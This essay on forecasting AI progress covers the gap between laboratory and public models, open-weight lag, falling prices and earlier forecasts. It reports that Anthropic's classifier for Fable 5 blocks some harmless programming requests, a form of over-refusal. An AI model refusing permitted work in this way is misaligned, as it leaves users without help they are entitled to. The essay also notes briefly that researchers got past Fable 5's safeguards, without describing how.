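Mythos Preview shows how much a forecast about models can differ from a forecast about public systems. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to offer this model to everyone but eventually wanted to release others of the same class. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme was extended to about 150 more organisations in early June.

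On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests to Fable 5 that resemble hacking, including some that are probably harmless.

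The public had Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic suspended it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on both versions on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software flaws. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

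The public therefore gained, lost and regained an ability within about three weeks, for reasons unrelated to how well the model worked. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the government restricted the new model over something that older, freely available models could already do.

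Even a released model may not answer every question. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests. Someone who tests Fable 5 on security work may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks, so two Anthropic customers can now have access to quite different abilities.

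Other companies have also held models back. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, before opening it to paying ChatGPT users. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but paying users got GPT-6.2 Astra on its release day, 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

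OpenAI already has a better model internally. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the company's chart of pretraining loss as rare transparency. The chart extends past GPT-6.2 Astra to an internal model, and Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, notes a further gap between the two. Some of what the public will see in 2027 may therefore depend on a model that OpenAI has already pretrained.

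### Why public progress can look more sudden

Progress looks more abrupt to the public when a company does not release some of its models, or holds several improvements back and releases them together. A constant delay of, say, three months would not have this effect, because the public would still see the same steps as the laboratory.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every two months, each 2.5 index points better than the last. It releases the January and July models but not the two in between. The table shows success rates on a task whose difficulty is midway between the January and July models on the index, calculated with the earlier formula for scores on a single test (with *s* = 2.5).

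| Month | Newest model in the laboratory | Newest model the public can use |
|---|---|---|
| January | 18% | 18% |
| March | 38% | 18% |
| May | 62% | 18% |
| July | 82% | 82% |

Performance improves steadily in the laboratory, while the public sees no change for six months and then a jump of 64 percentage points. Users might reasonably call the ability sudden, but they would be wrong to infer that anything abrupt happened in training.

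The Mythos case fits this pattern only partly, because Anthropic released newer Opus models between April and June, so the public saw some of the intermediate steps. In cybersecurity, most users never saw the jump. Skipping a model also doesn't guarantee a visible jump. The public went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and, by OpenAI's figures, the improvement at professional work was only moderate.

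Delayed releases cannot explain every surprise either. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki recalls that it felt surreal to watch answers to long-standing mathematics problems arrive one after another in a single chat thread. The change seemed sudden to him and his colleagues even though they could use every model the company had.

### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models make it much harder to withhold an ability, because anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's classifiers. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

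These figures can both be right, even though leaders gaining 14 points a year would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points, because a lag in time and a gap in ability are different measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on another index and finding when a closed model first reached it. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a lag of 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then, and nobody could yet say how long open-weight models would take to gain the other nine points.

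The lag may also be longer than it appears on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The private figure might be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. The lag also varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

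If open-weight models remain four to eight months behind closed ones, an open-weight model will match the overall score of December 2026's leading closed model between April and August 2027. The lag could grow if companies release fewer open-weight models. The lag for particular dangerous skills could be much shorter or longer than the average.

Prices for a fixed level of ability are falling too. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models, where competition between sellers keeps margins low, and adjusting for the falling price of hardware. After that adjustment, prices still fell by a factor of about three each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in two years and less than $4 in three, before any savings on hardware.

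Falling prices matter because an ordinary subscriber may have the same model as the heaviest users but can't afford to give it nearly as much work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth used about $23,000. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

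If algorithms alone keep cutting prices to a third each year, the median researcher's $2,400 of daily work will cost about $90 by late 2029. Many small businesses could afford that, though probably not most private users. Anyone still spending $2,400 by then will get much more for it, in line with the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe.

### Current forecasts and their conditions

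In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic expects that AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend in time horizons continues. Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach about 600 hours by the end of 2027, or 15 working weeks. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. Both figures are for tasks like METR's, and a model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

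The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a more specific rate (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). It puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Over 32 months, doubling every 4 months would multiply the horizon by 256, while doubling every 4.5 months would multiply it by 138. An error of two weeks in the current doubling time could therefore make a forecast for the end of 2028 wrong by almost a factor of two.

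OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the log-odds of its agents' success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks keep rising at the same rate as between March and October 2026, the success rate will go from 35 percent to a little over 90 percent by the target date. This projection is based on only two measurements.

Even if the extrapolation holds, completing a day's assignment is only part of a researcher's job. OpenAI's staff think they are still better than their agents at choosing which directions to pursue and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all confident that this advantage would last long.

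The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked a panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist saw an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

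These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because the panel's definition depends on the last occupation AI masters, while the time horizon depends on the kind of work models already do best. A model could do weeks of well-specified programming in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or school psychologist in 2040. Two people may agree about almost everything the public will have in between, even if one expects a public chatbot to finish a long programming job in 2028 and the other expects no artificial general intelligence until 2050.

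### How earlier forecasts turned out

Jacob Steinhardt, whose argument from the history of AI helped start the debate about emergence, set up a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their first predictions with the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. It scored 50.3 percent, which they had expected around 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1 percent, and the result was 67.5 percent.

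Forecasters erred in both directions. Progress was slower than they predicted on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures, so AI does not always beat expectations. Their forecasts were especially poor on mathematics, where they had few earlier results to draw on and where better training and written-out reasoning soon helped a great deal.

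*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) extended trends in computation, data and benchmark scores, and concluded that a model of 2030 would probably be better than people at certain tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics. Much of this has happened early. By April 2026, Anthropic was claiming that its model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in the following months other models solved open mathematics problems. Neither result quite establishes that models are better than the best people across a whole field. The forecast was still much more accurate than many based on intuition, and it named the right fields.

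Specialists underestimated progress on FrontierMath from the start. The best models solved about 2 percent of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the test in late 2024. A little over a month later, OpenAI reported 25 percent for its o3 model. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying o3's score was far better than his team had expected so soon.

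Company executives have an incentive to promise progress, and vague promises are hard to check. Around the launch of GPT-5.5 in 2026, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and predicted big leaps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. The mathematical results that began in May seem to support his prediction, but he had not said which leaps he meant, so progress in biology would probably have seemed to support it too. The same article reports that a growing number of researchers consider today's language models a dead end, a view that is just as hard to test without a date and a task.

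The expert panel may be underestimating progress, as forecasters did in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert underestimates it substantially. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect artificial general intelligence sooner, because benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work.

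### How firmly to hold an expectation

A trend is the best starting point for a forecast when somebody has measured the task repeatedly and models already succeed at it sometimes. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a forecast that extended the early scores would have been off by only a few months, which is close enough for most plans. A forecast for public systems should also add the delay before release. After Mythos Preview was announced, the public waited 63 days for a model of its class and 85 days for lasting access. The public still cannot freely use the hacking skills that made Mythos Preview famous.

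Forecasts more than a year or two ahead need wide margins of error, even for tasks that have been measured. The two doubling times in the first table differ by only three months, but by the end of 2028 the longer one gives an 80 percent horizon of about two and a half working weeks, and the shorter one gives about half a year.

Predictions about tasks that nobody has tested need even wider margins of error, even for current systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working for people who knew them well, succeeded in 72 percent of assignments to answer technical questions but in only 29 percent of those to build environments for training and testing models. An accountant or a translator who has seen only mathematics scores has no good reason to expect the success rate on her own work to fall within that range.

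She can narrow the range by saving ten tasks that her chatbot fails today and trying each one 20 times with every major release. Twenty failures on a task would not show that the ability is absent, since a model with a success rate of up to about 14 percent could plausibly fail all 20 tries. But if a later version gets a task right 15 times out of 20, she will know that the ability has become useful to her, though not whether it appeared suddenly or had been growing for a year.
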